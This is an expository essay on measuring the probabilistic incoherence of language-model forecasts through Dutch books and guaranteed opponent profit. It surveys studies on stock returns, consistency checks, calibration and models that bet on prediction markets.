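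One objection is that the model makes no mistake when it gives a claim different probabilities in formal and informal texts. Style is evidence about who wrote a text, and a good predictor should use it. "The writer of a formal text will assert the claim" and "the writer of an informal text will assert the claim" are different propositions, so assigning them different probabilities does not by itself make a Dutch book possible.

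Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that the evidence disappears when people use the model to answer questions, because the person asking chooses the wording freely and that choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The 0.7 and 0.3 are good predictions of what authors will write, but they become exploitable when someone uses them as prices for the claim itself. The reply seems right if the wordings are equivalent, as with a careful translation, but it does not apply if one wording includes information that the other lacks.

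The theorem covers only models that fit their training text perfectly. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, which could reduce the differences or add new ones, so the size of the differences has to be measured.

### Dragonevskiy's first experiment

In his first experiment, E-A0, Dragonevskiy tested four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 600 sets of related claims. A set might contain a claim and its negation, or three claims comparing the heights of mountains. Some sets were about real places and others about invented things. He used three formats (yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian) and took each price from the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer.

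Before running the experiment, he decided to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit within formats was below 0.05 for every model. All four medians were below 0.05. He accepted that result for the measure he had chosen, then looked for other ways to exploit the models. In an unplanned analysis, he compared prices for the same claim in the Russian yes-or-no and English true-or-false formats.

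| Model | Median profit within formats | Mean profit across formats | Claims with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The cross-format profits look much larger, but a few very profitable claims can raise a mean without affecting a median. The two formats also differ in language, so the results do not show how much of the gap comes from wording alone. Dragonevskiy says the pattern matches his theorem but does not test it, since he found it after seeing the data.

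Some large profits also did not show in the medians within formats, because these combined several kinds of book, most of which a model that is nearly certain of everything can easily avoid. They were clearer in bets on a claim and its negation, where the median profit against the smallest model in Russian was 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. To lose that much, a model must assign probabilities near 1 to both the claim and its negation, or near 0 to both.

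The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but the median profit from negation and rewording was between 0.43 and 0.48 for questions about mountain heights and river lengths. A later check showed that this model was close to certain in nearly all its answers, so its low overall median profit is weak evidence of good judgement.

Some apparent incoherence came from errors in reading the answers:

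- In the first run, a Cyrillic letter used as an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run.
- One model's reasoning mode put other text where the program expected the first answer token.
- Answers in the numbered format had little correlation with the other two formats and flipped when he added an irrelevant introduction. He left this format out of the cross-format comparison.

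He had excluded sets where less than half the probability fell on valid answers, but this filter alone caught none of the three errors. He found them because they produced suspicious profits between formats. An opponent could collect those profits only from a system that misread the model's answers in the same way.

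## Guaranteed losses in language-model forecasts

When a model gives two different prices for the same claim, an opponent can easily see that she should buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. A dozen related forecasts may allow many Dutch books, and the most profitable one is harder to spot. The opponent needs a method for finding it, and anyone comparing models needs a common measure of its profit.

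### The most profitable book

Suppose a model states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for n events, and the opponent chooses stakes b₁, …, bₙ, negative where she sells. As in the Dutch book theorem, her profit in any one case is

b₁(t₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(tₙ − pₙ),

where each t is 1 if the event happens in that case and 0 if it does not. She wants the lowest of these profits to be as high as possible. Doubling every stake would double it, so the sizes of the stakes may add up to at most 1. The best she can do under this limit is the guaranteed profit. It is 0 if the forecasts are coherent.

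This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of unknown numbers subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The unknowns are the stakes and a number g. She makes g as large as possible while keeping her profit in every case at least g. Standard software solves such problems quickly when the list of cases is short.

The economist Isaiah Andrews proposed using this program to evaluate and train language models. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that it needs only the forecasts and the logical relations between the events, so it can be run before the outcomes are known. If the guaranteed profit is 0, some probability distribution fits all the forecasts, and no further test of them could find an inconsistency.

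Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day. They divided returns by their recent standard deviation, so a return of 1 is a fairly typical rise. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. The opponent buys both narrow bets and sells the wide one, with a $1 stake on each.

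| Return | Buys "−1 to 0" at $0.4000 | Buys "0 to 1" at $0.3833 | Sells "−1 to 1" at $0.8167 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | +$0.6000 | −$0.3833 | −$0.1833 | +$0.0334 |
| 0 to 1 | −$0.4000 | +$0.6167 | −$0.1833 | +$0.0334 |
| Anything else | −$0.4000 | −$0.3833 | +$0.8167 | +$0.0334 |

She wins 3.34 cents on a total stake of $3, a guaranteed profit of 0.0111 per dollar staked. The model had given 14 forecasts for that day, and the solution to the linear program assigns no stake to the other 11.

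### Guaranteed profit as a distance

If the forecasts are made coherent by moving each one up or down, with the largest adjustment kept as small as possible, that largest adjustment always equals the guaranteed profit. In the example, the two narrow forecasts sum to 0.0334 less than the wide one. Raising each narrow forecast by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are coherent apart from rounding. Smaller adjustments would not be enough, because at least one of the three forecasts must move by a third of the gap or more to close it.

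One half of the proof shows that no book can guarantee a profit larger than this adjustment. Suppose some coherent set of forecasts is within a distance d of the model's forecast for every event. At the coherent prices, any finite set of bets has an expected profit of zero. The model's prices improve each bet for the opponent by at most d per unit of stake, so her expected total profit under the coherent probabilities is at most d. Her worst result cannot be better than her average result, so her guaranteed profit is also at most d.

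The other half shows that if no coherent set of forecasts is within d, some book wins more than d. We can plot the forecasts as a point, as in de Finetti's proof for the Brier score, and draw a box around it that extends by d in every direction. The coherent forecasts fill a flat-sided shape whose corners are the possible cases. Since no coherent set is within d, the box and the shape do not touch, and a flat surface fits between them. The direction this surface faces gives the stakes for the book. Every corner of the shape lies beyond the surface, so the book wins more than d in every case.

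Andrews and Sarkar prove both halves together with the minimax theorem. The opponent's linear program has a "dual", a second problem with the same answer, which is to make the model's forecasts coherent while keeping the largest adjustment as small as possible. So a guaranteed profit of 0.2 means that every coherent set of forecasts differs from the model's by at least 0.2 on some event. The measure covers only weak coherence, so a model can quote 0 for something possible and the opponent's guaranteed profit can still be 0.

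### What to divide the loss by

The statisticians who first measured incoherence this way also considered dividing the sure loss by several quantities other than the total stake. In the preprint *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) divided it by an "escrow", the money that one side would have to set aside to cover its possible losses. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), they compared six ways of scaling the loss. The table applies four of them to an agent who quotes 0.6 for both an event and its negation, and so loses 20 cents on two $1 bets.

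| The 20-cent loss divided by | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's possible losses on the two bets | $1.20 | 0.17 |
| The opponent's possible losses on the two bets | $0.80 | 0.25 |
| The total stake | $2.00 | 0.10 |
| The larger of the two stakes | $1.00 | 0.20 |

The escrows are easy to interpret but sometimes give strange results. An agent who sells a guaranteed dollar for 95 cents and one who sells it for 50 cents both lose everything they set aside, so both have a rate of 1. Dividing the loss by the total stake instead gives rates of 0.05 and 0.50. In 2002, Schervish and colleagues thought this version had better mathematical properties but had not found a practical interpretation for it.

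Computer scientists had meanwhile been measuring inconsistency in databases of probabilities by how much the probabilities would have to change to become consistent. In *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, De Bona and Finger (2014) showed that this measure is the same as the one based on betting losses. As in the proof above, the sure loss per unit of total stake equals the largest change to any one probability, when the changes are chosen to make that largest change as small as possible.

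The measure counts only the most profitable Dutch book. Suppose one agent quotes 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, and a second agent quotes the same and also quotes 0.6 for each side of an unrelated question. The second seems more incoherent, but an opponent with a fixed total stake wins 0.1 per unit from either agent. The philosopher Julia Staffel proposed limiting each bet separately. De Bona and Finger adapt her proposal by letting each stake be anything up to 1, and prove that for unconditional forecasts the sure loss then equals the sum of the adjustments instead of the largest one. The two agents score 0.2 and 0.4 on that measure.

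Staffel's approach is better for judging how incoherent a person is overall, but its result tends to grow with the number of questions. The total stake is the natural limit for measuring how much an opponent can win with a given amount of betting.

### Why an opponent may miss a book

The linear program needs a list of cases, and each new event can double the list's length. The four ranges for one stock's return make only four cases, but 30 unrelated yes-or-no questions make more than a billion. Column generation adds cases only as needed, and De Bona and Finger cite programs that handle thousands of probabilities this way.

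No known method quickly checks every set of forecasts for coherence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 to each item on a long list of complicated statements. Its forecasts are coherent only if all the statements can be true together, and deciding whether they can is the classic NP-complete problem. Confirming that forecasts are coherent can be much easier than finding out whether they are. If m forecasts are coherent, some probability distribution over at most m + 1 cases fits them all, and someone who has found it can show it to others to check.

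A realistic opponent will therefore search for books that combine only a few forecasts. Dragonevskiy considers opponents who can combine at most k forecasts at a time, using a fixed list of logical rules. For any fixed k, the time needed to check every such book grows only polynomially with the number of forecasts. But forecasts that pass all these checks can still be open to a book that combines more than k of them.

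Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara will each vote yes or no. A model gives a probability of 0.8 to each of three claims: that Ann and Bob will vote differently, that Bob and Cara will, and that Ann and Cara will. At least two of the three people must vote the same way, so at most two of the claims can be true. An opponent can sell the model a bet on each claim for $0.80 that pays $1 if the claim is true. She collects $2.40 and pays back at most $2, which guarantees her a profit of at least $0.40, or about $0.13 per bet. Any two of the forecasts are coherent together, so checking them in pairs would not reveal this opportunity.

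### Checking one rule at a time

The first tests of language models looked for violations of particular rules. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the models of the time violated the laws of probability in some of the same systematic ways as people do. Like people, the models also varied most in their answers to repeated questions about one event when its probability was middling. Zhu and Griffiths drew a parallel with a theory that people judge a probability by imagining a few instances, counting how many contain the event, and adjusting the result towards one half. This adjustment produces Dutch books. For example, if it raises the probability of each of three equally likely outcomes from ⅓ to 0.4, the probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

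In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language-model forecasters against ten consistency rules, using questions about real events. They took some of the questions from forecasting sites and generated others from news articles, then used a language model to write logically related versions. They put each question to the forecaster separately.

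They measured inconsistency by a trader's profit against an automated market that opens at the model's forecasts and pays according to the logarithmic score. If the model gives p to a claim and q to its negation, the trader can guarantee

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Paleka and colleagues' measure is 0.010 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1, so the guaranteed profit is 0.05 per unit of total stake for both. Like the logarithmic score, the measure penalizes errors near 0 and 1 much more heavily.

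A check counted as failed if this profit was at least 0.01. The table shows some results for OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models.

| Rule | Failed, forecasting sites | Failed, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| A claim is no more probable than anything it implies | 27% | 18% |
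| The multiplication law for conditional probability | 41% | 66% |

More consistent forecasters also tended to have better (lower) Brier scores. Over all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for those from news articles. Inconsistency on the multiplication law was the best predictor of Brier score, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, while inconsistency on negation was a poor one, at 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues tested only a small number of forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because stronger models do better at both tasks. A model's error rate on a general knowledge test also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38.

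They then tried to repair the forecasts. For each question, their program generated related questions, collected forecasts for them, and replaced the original answer with the probability the trader would have moved the market to. With GPT-4o-mini as the forecaster, this improved consistency on the rules they used for the repair, but it did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules.

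The missing gain in accuracy is consistent with the dominance theorem, which concerns the total penalty for a whole set of forecasts. The repaired system reports only one forecast from each set, and that one may get worse. For example, if a forecaster changes 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain to 0.5 each, and it rains, the forecast for rain is less accurate than it was.

The repaired answers can also disagree with each other. If the model gives 0.5 to a claim, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording, repairing the first two answers together produces about 0.55, and repairing the last two together produces about 0.65. A forecaster who knows nothing could also pass several of the checks by answering 0.5 to every question, which satisfies the rules for negation and rewording.

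### Fifteen models and one hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar computed the guaranteed profit over all of a model's forecasts at once. They chose two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, making 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in some combination of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above.

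There are 14 such combinations, excluding the certain one and the impossible one. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a new session so that the model could not see its other answers. They collected 365,100 responses across 15 models and many variations on the prompt.

The mean guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. With a total stake of $100 on each stock-day, an opponent would have won an average of 21 cents from the first and $19.94 from the second. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding explains very little of this profit. The models answered to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

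GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025, well before some of the other models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models are not always more coherent. The ranking may partly reflect how much each model reasoned, since each ran with its provider's default setting.

Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.91. The models could differ substantially in quality despite this narrow range, because most of the Brier score for a daily stock return comes from randomness that no forecaster can remove. If the best model had stated the true chances, a model scoring 0.019 higher would have a typical error of about 0.14 (the square root of 0.019) in its probabilities. Guaranteed profit contains no such randomness, and perfectly coherent forecasts score exactly 0 on that measure.

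The Brier score also squares the adjustments that would make the forecasts coherent, and here it averages them over 14 forecasts. A guaranteed profit of 0.2 may therefore show only that a coherent set would have scored better by a few thousandths per forecast, so a model can be very exploitable but only slightly less accurate than its rivals.

### Questions with more logical links

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for their remaining experiments, partly because it had seemed especially coherent in early trials. In one experiment, they asked it about two stocks on the same day. Adding 16 questions about both stocks together, such as whether both returns would be below −1, raised the mean guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than doubling it.

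Extra forecasts should increase the guaranteed profit somewhat, because they give the opponent more bets to choose from and she can ignore any that do not help. A comparison between sets of eight forecasts separates this effect from that of the logical links. Each set contained forecasts for the four ranges of stock A and four joint forecasts about both stocks. In the "linked" sets, the joint forecasts covered every way stock A could fall in one range, so to be coherent they had to add up to the forecast for that range. In the "dispersed" sets, they were spread over different ranges. The guaranteed profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison over two days.

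The guaranteed profit was also larger when the questions concerned a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead. It was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the original figure. The coherence of these forecasts can be measured now, years before anyone can score their accuracy.

### Instructions, headlines and irrelevant notes

The wording of the prompt had large effects, even with the same 14 events.

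| Change | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| State how many past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count them itself, then apply its judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its negation together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
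| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost 0 |

Telling a model how to make a forecast made it less coherent. A model that only reported past frequencies would be coherent, since frequencies obey the probability axioms. But the instructions ended with a request for judgement, and 14 separate judgements need not fit together. A headline probably has a similar effect, because each session requires a new judgement of how much the news matters.

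Averaging several answers to the same question helped only a little. The guaranteed profit from betting against the averaged forecasts is at most the average of the guaranteed profits from betting against the separate forecasts. But GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95 percent of the time, so most of its incoherence was not random.

Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the person requesting the forecast, which arguably should not have changed it. Most of the notes increased the guaranteed profit, some by a factor of about ten. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a remark that the requester knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70 percent. Mentioning a phone battery at 70 percent or having had coffee that morning also had an effect.

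Even a weak pull towards a number can cause a guaranteed loss. If a note moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7, probabilities for the four ranges that had added up to 1 would add up to 0.9 + 4 × 0.07 = 1.18. The opponent sells the model a bet on each range and wins 0.18/4 = 0.045 per unit of stake. In the experiment, every question in a set came with the same note. An opponent who writes her own prompts could attach an optimistic note to the questions on which she wants to sell bets and a pessimistic one to the others.

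### One conversation or many

Asking all 14 questions together left only about as much incoherence as rounding would produce. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast when they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 groups of related questions about politics, technology and other current events. When each question had its own chat, more than half the groups allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, the figure fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one group for Gemma.

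Filbry and colleagues conclude that these models can apply the elementary rules of probability but lack a lasting set of beliefs to draw on in different chats. The first part seems right. But a model that has already given a claim 0.63 in the same chat can get 0.37 for its negation by subtraction, so agreement within a chat is weak evidence that the 0.63 was well founded. Such agreement also gives little protection against an opponent who can start a new chat for each question.

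### Newer models

Potash (*Latent Coherence*, 2026) tested seven models in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. He asked about claims that depend on an unknown fact, which the model has to infer from records in the prompt. For example, a news source reports a claim, and the model judges whether the source is careful from how often its earlier reports were right. The model states four probabilities, each in a separate call: that the claim is true, that the source is careful, that the claim is true if the source is careful, and that the claim is true if the source is careless.

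These answers have to satisfy the law of total probability. If the source is careful with probability 0.6, and the claim has probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.5 if it is careless, the claim should have probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash measured the gap between this figure and the model's direct answer in log-odds, where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. He also asked some questions in three wordings to see which gaps persisted across wordings.

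| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap is a root mean square, so a few large gaps can make it bigger than the mean, as they do for DeepSeek. The estimates are also imprecise because the main comparison has only 90 items. There is clear evidence of a persistent gap for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, but not for the other three models.

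On the ordinary probability scale, the average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. To exploit such a gap, an opponent needs a bet on the claim and an equal conditional bet for each kind of source, plus smaller bets on which kind it is. The total stake is therefore at least three times the stake on the claim, so a gap of 1.5 points guarantees the opponent at most 0.005 per unit staked. This is close to GPT-OSS-120B's result on stock returns, although the tasks are very different.

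All the models were almost perfectly coherent on the synthetic questions when the prompt stated every number and left only calculation. Incoherence appeared mainly when the evidence was verbal or the claim had several parts. Longer reasoning did not improve coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, Gemini and GLM used between 4,400 and 7,200.

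Within every model, larger gaps correlated with larger errors, with coefficients between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly automatic, because if two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. The less accurate answer was usually the direct one for Gemini and the calculated one for Haiku.

GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but most of GLM's gap came from changes in wording, and averaging across wordings would reduce that part. The source of the gap matters less to an opponent who can choose the wording, so a model with no persistent gap may still be exploitable.

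The method of reading the probability also affects the size of the guaranteed loss. *Beyond Calibration* (September 2026) compared the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B gave to a claim and to its negation. The violation, which is the amount by which the two probabilities miss adding up to 1, was 0.293 when measured from the probability of the first answer token and 0.122 when the model wrote out a number. An opponent's guaranteed profit is half the violation, or about 0.15 and 0.06. For Jev, a model designed to return probabilities directly, the violation was 0.064.

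### From stock returns to other forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar studied only stock returns, where the prompt lists 60 past results and a model can answer coherently by counting them. Questions about elections or wars come with no such list. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench, a collection of questions from prediction markets and public datasets. The model's probabilities for a claim and its negation typically summed to about 0.22 more or less than 1 (a mean squared error of 0.047). For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the sum was typically off by about 0.47.

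These errors are far larger than GPT-OSS-120B's on stock returns. Part of the difference may arise because the system searched for evidence separately for each question and could have found different articles. Although the cause would not matter to an opponent, it would matter to an investigator, because a forecaster with different evidence on two occasions can reasonably give different answers.

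The choice of questions matters within a domain too. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A on the English questions. But on a second set of questions, which tested whether forecasts rise or fall in step with the strength of some factor, the same three models got the order wrong in about 30 percent of cases. Such a reversal does not always permit a Dutch book, but it shows that passing one familiar check can reveal little about how a model will do on another.

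Adding events cannot lower the guaranteed profit if the model's existing answers stay the same. An opponent might therefore win more than 0.002, the figure for GPT-OSS-120B on 14 events, by asking it other questions. Comparisons between models are fair only if the questions are the same. Andrews adds that the questions should also give the model a single role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is not clear that answers given in different roles have to agree.

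Nobody could trade at any of these prices, and Andrews and Sarkar present the profits as a measure of incoherence, not as financial returns. If a company did offer bets at a model's forecasts, even small costs would eliminate the guaranteed profit against the most coherent models. A fee of half a cent per dollar staked would exceed the opponent's average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B, which is about a fifth of a cent. Against Mistral Small 3.2, the opponent would still keep more than 19 cents per dollar after the fee.

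## Losses from coherent but inaccurate or overconfident model probabilities

A model can lose money betting on its forecasts even if they allow an opponent no guaranteed profit. Suppose a model gives a home win a probability of 0.6, a draw 0 and an away win 0.4. These forecasts are coherent, so the linear program returns 0, the best possible result. But an opponent can get a free bet from the model that pays $1 if the match is drawn, as with the agent who ruled out a draw.

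The program evaluates bets only by the opponent's lowest result. For this weak Dutch book, that result is $0, the same as if she had placed no bets, so the dollar she might win does not count.

The guaranteed profit is the distance from the model's forecasts to the nearest coherent set of forecasts, which is 0 here because the model's forecasts are already coherent. Measuring the distance to the strictly coherent forecasts instead would not help, because that distance is also 0. Raising the draw's probability from 0 to a small enough positive number, and lowering the others to match, gives strictly coherent forecasts as close to the originals as we like.

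A different linear program can find the free bet. It maximises the sum of the opponent's results, requiring each to be at least zero and again limiting the total stake to $1. The maximum is 0 exactly when the forecasts are strictly coherent. For the football forecasts it is $1, but it drops to 0 if the draw gets any positive probability, so the program detects weak Dutch books without measuring how much they matter.

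Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that their measure ignores dogmatism. They give the example of a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. This forecaster would score a perfect 0 on their 14 questions about a stock's next daily return. It would also give away bets that the return will be below 1, which pay out on most days.

### Rounding to 0 or 1

A model may report a probability of 0 without being certain that the event won't happen. Suppose 250 people enter a contest, each with a 0.4 percent chance of winning, and the model rounds its probabilities to the nearest percent, so it reports 0 for everyone. An opponent who takes one free bet has a weak Dutch book. If she takes all 250, she is certain to collect $1, as in de Finetti's lottery, and her guaranteed profit is 1/250, or 0.004 per unit of stake. The linear program finds this larger book. If the model had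 reported probabilities for only 249 of the contestants, the program would return 0, although the opponent could still hold 249 free bets.

Estimating probabilities from repeated samples has a similar effect. If a model gives a certain answer one time in a hundred, that answer will be missing from about 37 percent of batches of 100 replies, and its estimated probability from those batches will be 0.

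### Near-certain answers in Dragonevskiy's experiment

Probabilities very close to 0 or 1 can also make a model look more coherent than its knowledge justifies. In the first experiment by Dragonevskiy, Qwen2.5-7B had a median guaranteed profit of only 0.0001. In a later experiment, E-A3, he checked how extreme its answers were, using a measure he called informativeness:

1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

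H is the entropy of the forecast and is largest at p = 0.5. Informativeness is therefore 0 for a forecast of 0.5, about 0.28 for 0.8, 0.71 for 0.95 and 1 for complete certainty.

Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 almost everywhere. The 10th percentile of its scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across question types, so at least nine in ten of its answers were probabilities of roughly 0.95 or higher, or 0.05 or lower. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also scored close to 1 on nearly every type of question, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

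Certainty is reasonable for a model that has learned the answers, so the score alone does not show a fault. But the test also included invented people and places, and the probability that one invented mountain is higher than another should be about 0.5. SmolLM3-3B's answers did differ between the two kinds of question, with informativeness 0.34 to 0.48 higher for real things than for invented ones. Dragonevskiy suspects that the Qwen pattern comes from the training that followed initial text prediction, but one model from another family is weak evidence for this.

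He concludes that larger models seemed more coherent partly because of "confident degeneration", in which near-certain answers can pass most coherence tests even if they are all wrong.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested the same Qwen model on questions with known outcomes. Six models received only the text of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. On the roughly 1,500 questions settled after June 2025, Qwen2.5-7B had a Brier score of 0.234 (lower is better). Giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored better, from 0.183 to 0.192, although the training data of the newest ones may have included some of the outcomes.

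### Betting against a model's track record

An opponent who knows that a model is badly calibrated can profit without knowing anything about the events themselves. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange similar to Polymarket. All the questions closed after October 1, 2025, which was after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Brier score, 0.227, slightly better than the 0.240 for always stating the overall frequency of "yes". Its most confident forecasts were its worst calibrated:

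| Claude Opus 4.5's forecast | Questions | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 36 | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| Above 90% | 20 | 94.6% | 70.0% |

Suppose an opponent had bought a $1 bet from the model on each of the first 36 events and sold it one on each of the other 20, all at the model's prices. She would have made about $10 on a total stake of $56, or 18 cents per dollar. That is almost ninety times the average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B on stock returns. The estimate is generous because the pattern comes from the same 56 questions, and she could not have been sure of it in advance.

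The other models' scores in this test are doubtful. Nel asked for the probability of "yes" and scored the numbers as such. But GPT-5.2 gave more than 50 percent on 299 questions while answering "yes" on only 69, so it was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it chose. Three other models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. This mismatch undermines Nel's finding that longer reasoning made calibration worse. GPT-5.2 still seems overconfident, since its yes-or-no answer was wrong 28 percent of the time when it stated more than 90 percent confidence.

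Models can also be underconfident. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok search the web and forecast all 104 matches about a day before each kickoff. All four were underconfident, because the results they favoured happened more often than they predicted. An opponent who had learned from the Kalshi questions to bet against confident forecasts would probably have lost money on these matches.

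The betting market had a better Brier score than every model, but the best model was close, at 0.471 against the market's 0.469 (summed over the three possible results). The models' probabilities for the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, so even an opponent who knew everything in the betting odds would have had little advantage over the models.

Expert opponents have also been losing their advantage. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots on the site Metaculus. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The last difference is far too small to rule out chance. But a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual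 bot.

### Models that trade

Several tests in 2026 had models bet as well as forecast. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) gave seven models news and prices for 5,097 Polymarket questions from one week in February. The models could skip any question, and the researchers calculated what each purchase would have cost from the offers on the exchange at the time. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six models $10,000 in real money to trade on Kalshi, and later had them trade on Polymarket too. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models build statistical forecasts and bet on a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five runs per model. In the World Cup test, each model could bet up to $100 of virtual money on every match.

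| Test | Setting | Range of returns | Models with a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Polymarket, simulated purchases | −25.2% to +17.6% of money invested | 2 of 7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Kalshi, real money, 57 days | −30.8% to −16.0% of starting money | 0 of 6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Polymarket, real money, 4 weeks | −2.7% to 0.0% of starting money | 0 of 6 |
| Grady and colleagues | Premier League, simulated season | −89.6% to −7.9% of starting money, on average | 0 of 5 |
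| Ding and colleagues | World Cup, virtual money | −18.1% to +10.3% of money staked | 3 of 4 |

In PolyBench, only MiMo-V2-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash made a profit, returning 17.6 and 6.2 percent. Their gains depended on a few long shots that each returned more than ten times the investment. MiMo's average return per trade was only 0.02 times the standard deviation of those returns. Even over 5,100 trades, that average is less than two standard errors above zero, so MiMo's profit may have been luck.

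GPT-OSS-120B lost 17.8 percent. Its average loss was 0.22 standard deviations, which would be hard to attribute to chance over even a thousand independent trades. Of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, it had allowed the lowest guaranteed profit. The tasks differ, but its coherence on stock returns did not make it a good trader.

The Premier League test shows how forecast accuracy and stake size together affect a bettor's fortune. A bettor who gives an event probability p and follows Kelly's rule at price q, with no bookmaker's margin, multiplies their fortune by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The logarithm of this multiplier is the market's logarithmic penalty minus the bettor's, so the bettor's fortune tends to grow only if their average penalty is lower than the market's.

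GPT-5.4's average penalty was 0.016 higher than the market's on the bets it placed. With full Kelly stakes, 115 such bets would have left it with about 16 percent of its money. It lost only 7.9 percent on average because it staked far less. In one run, it concluded that it had no advantage and switched to penny bets. In another model's run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for cautious Kelly stakes but never used it, and the run ended when it accidentally put 98 percent of its remaining money on a single match.

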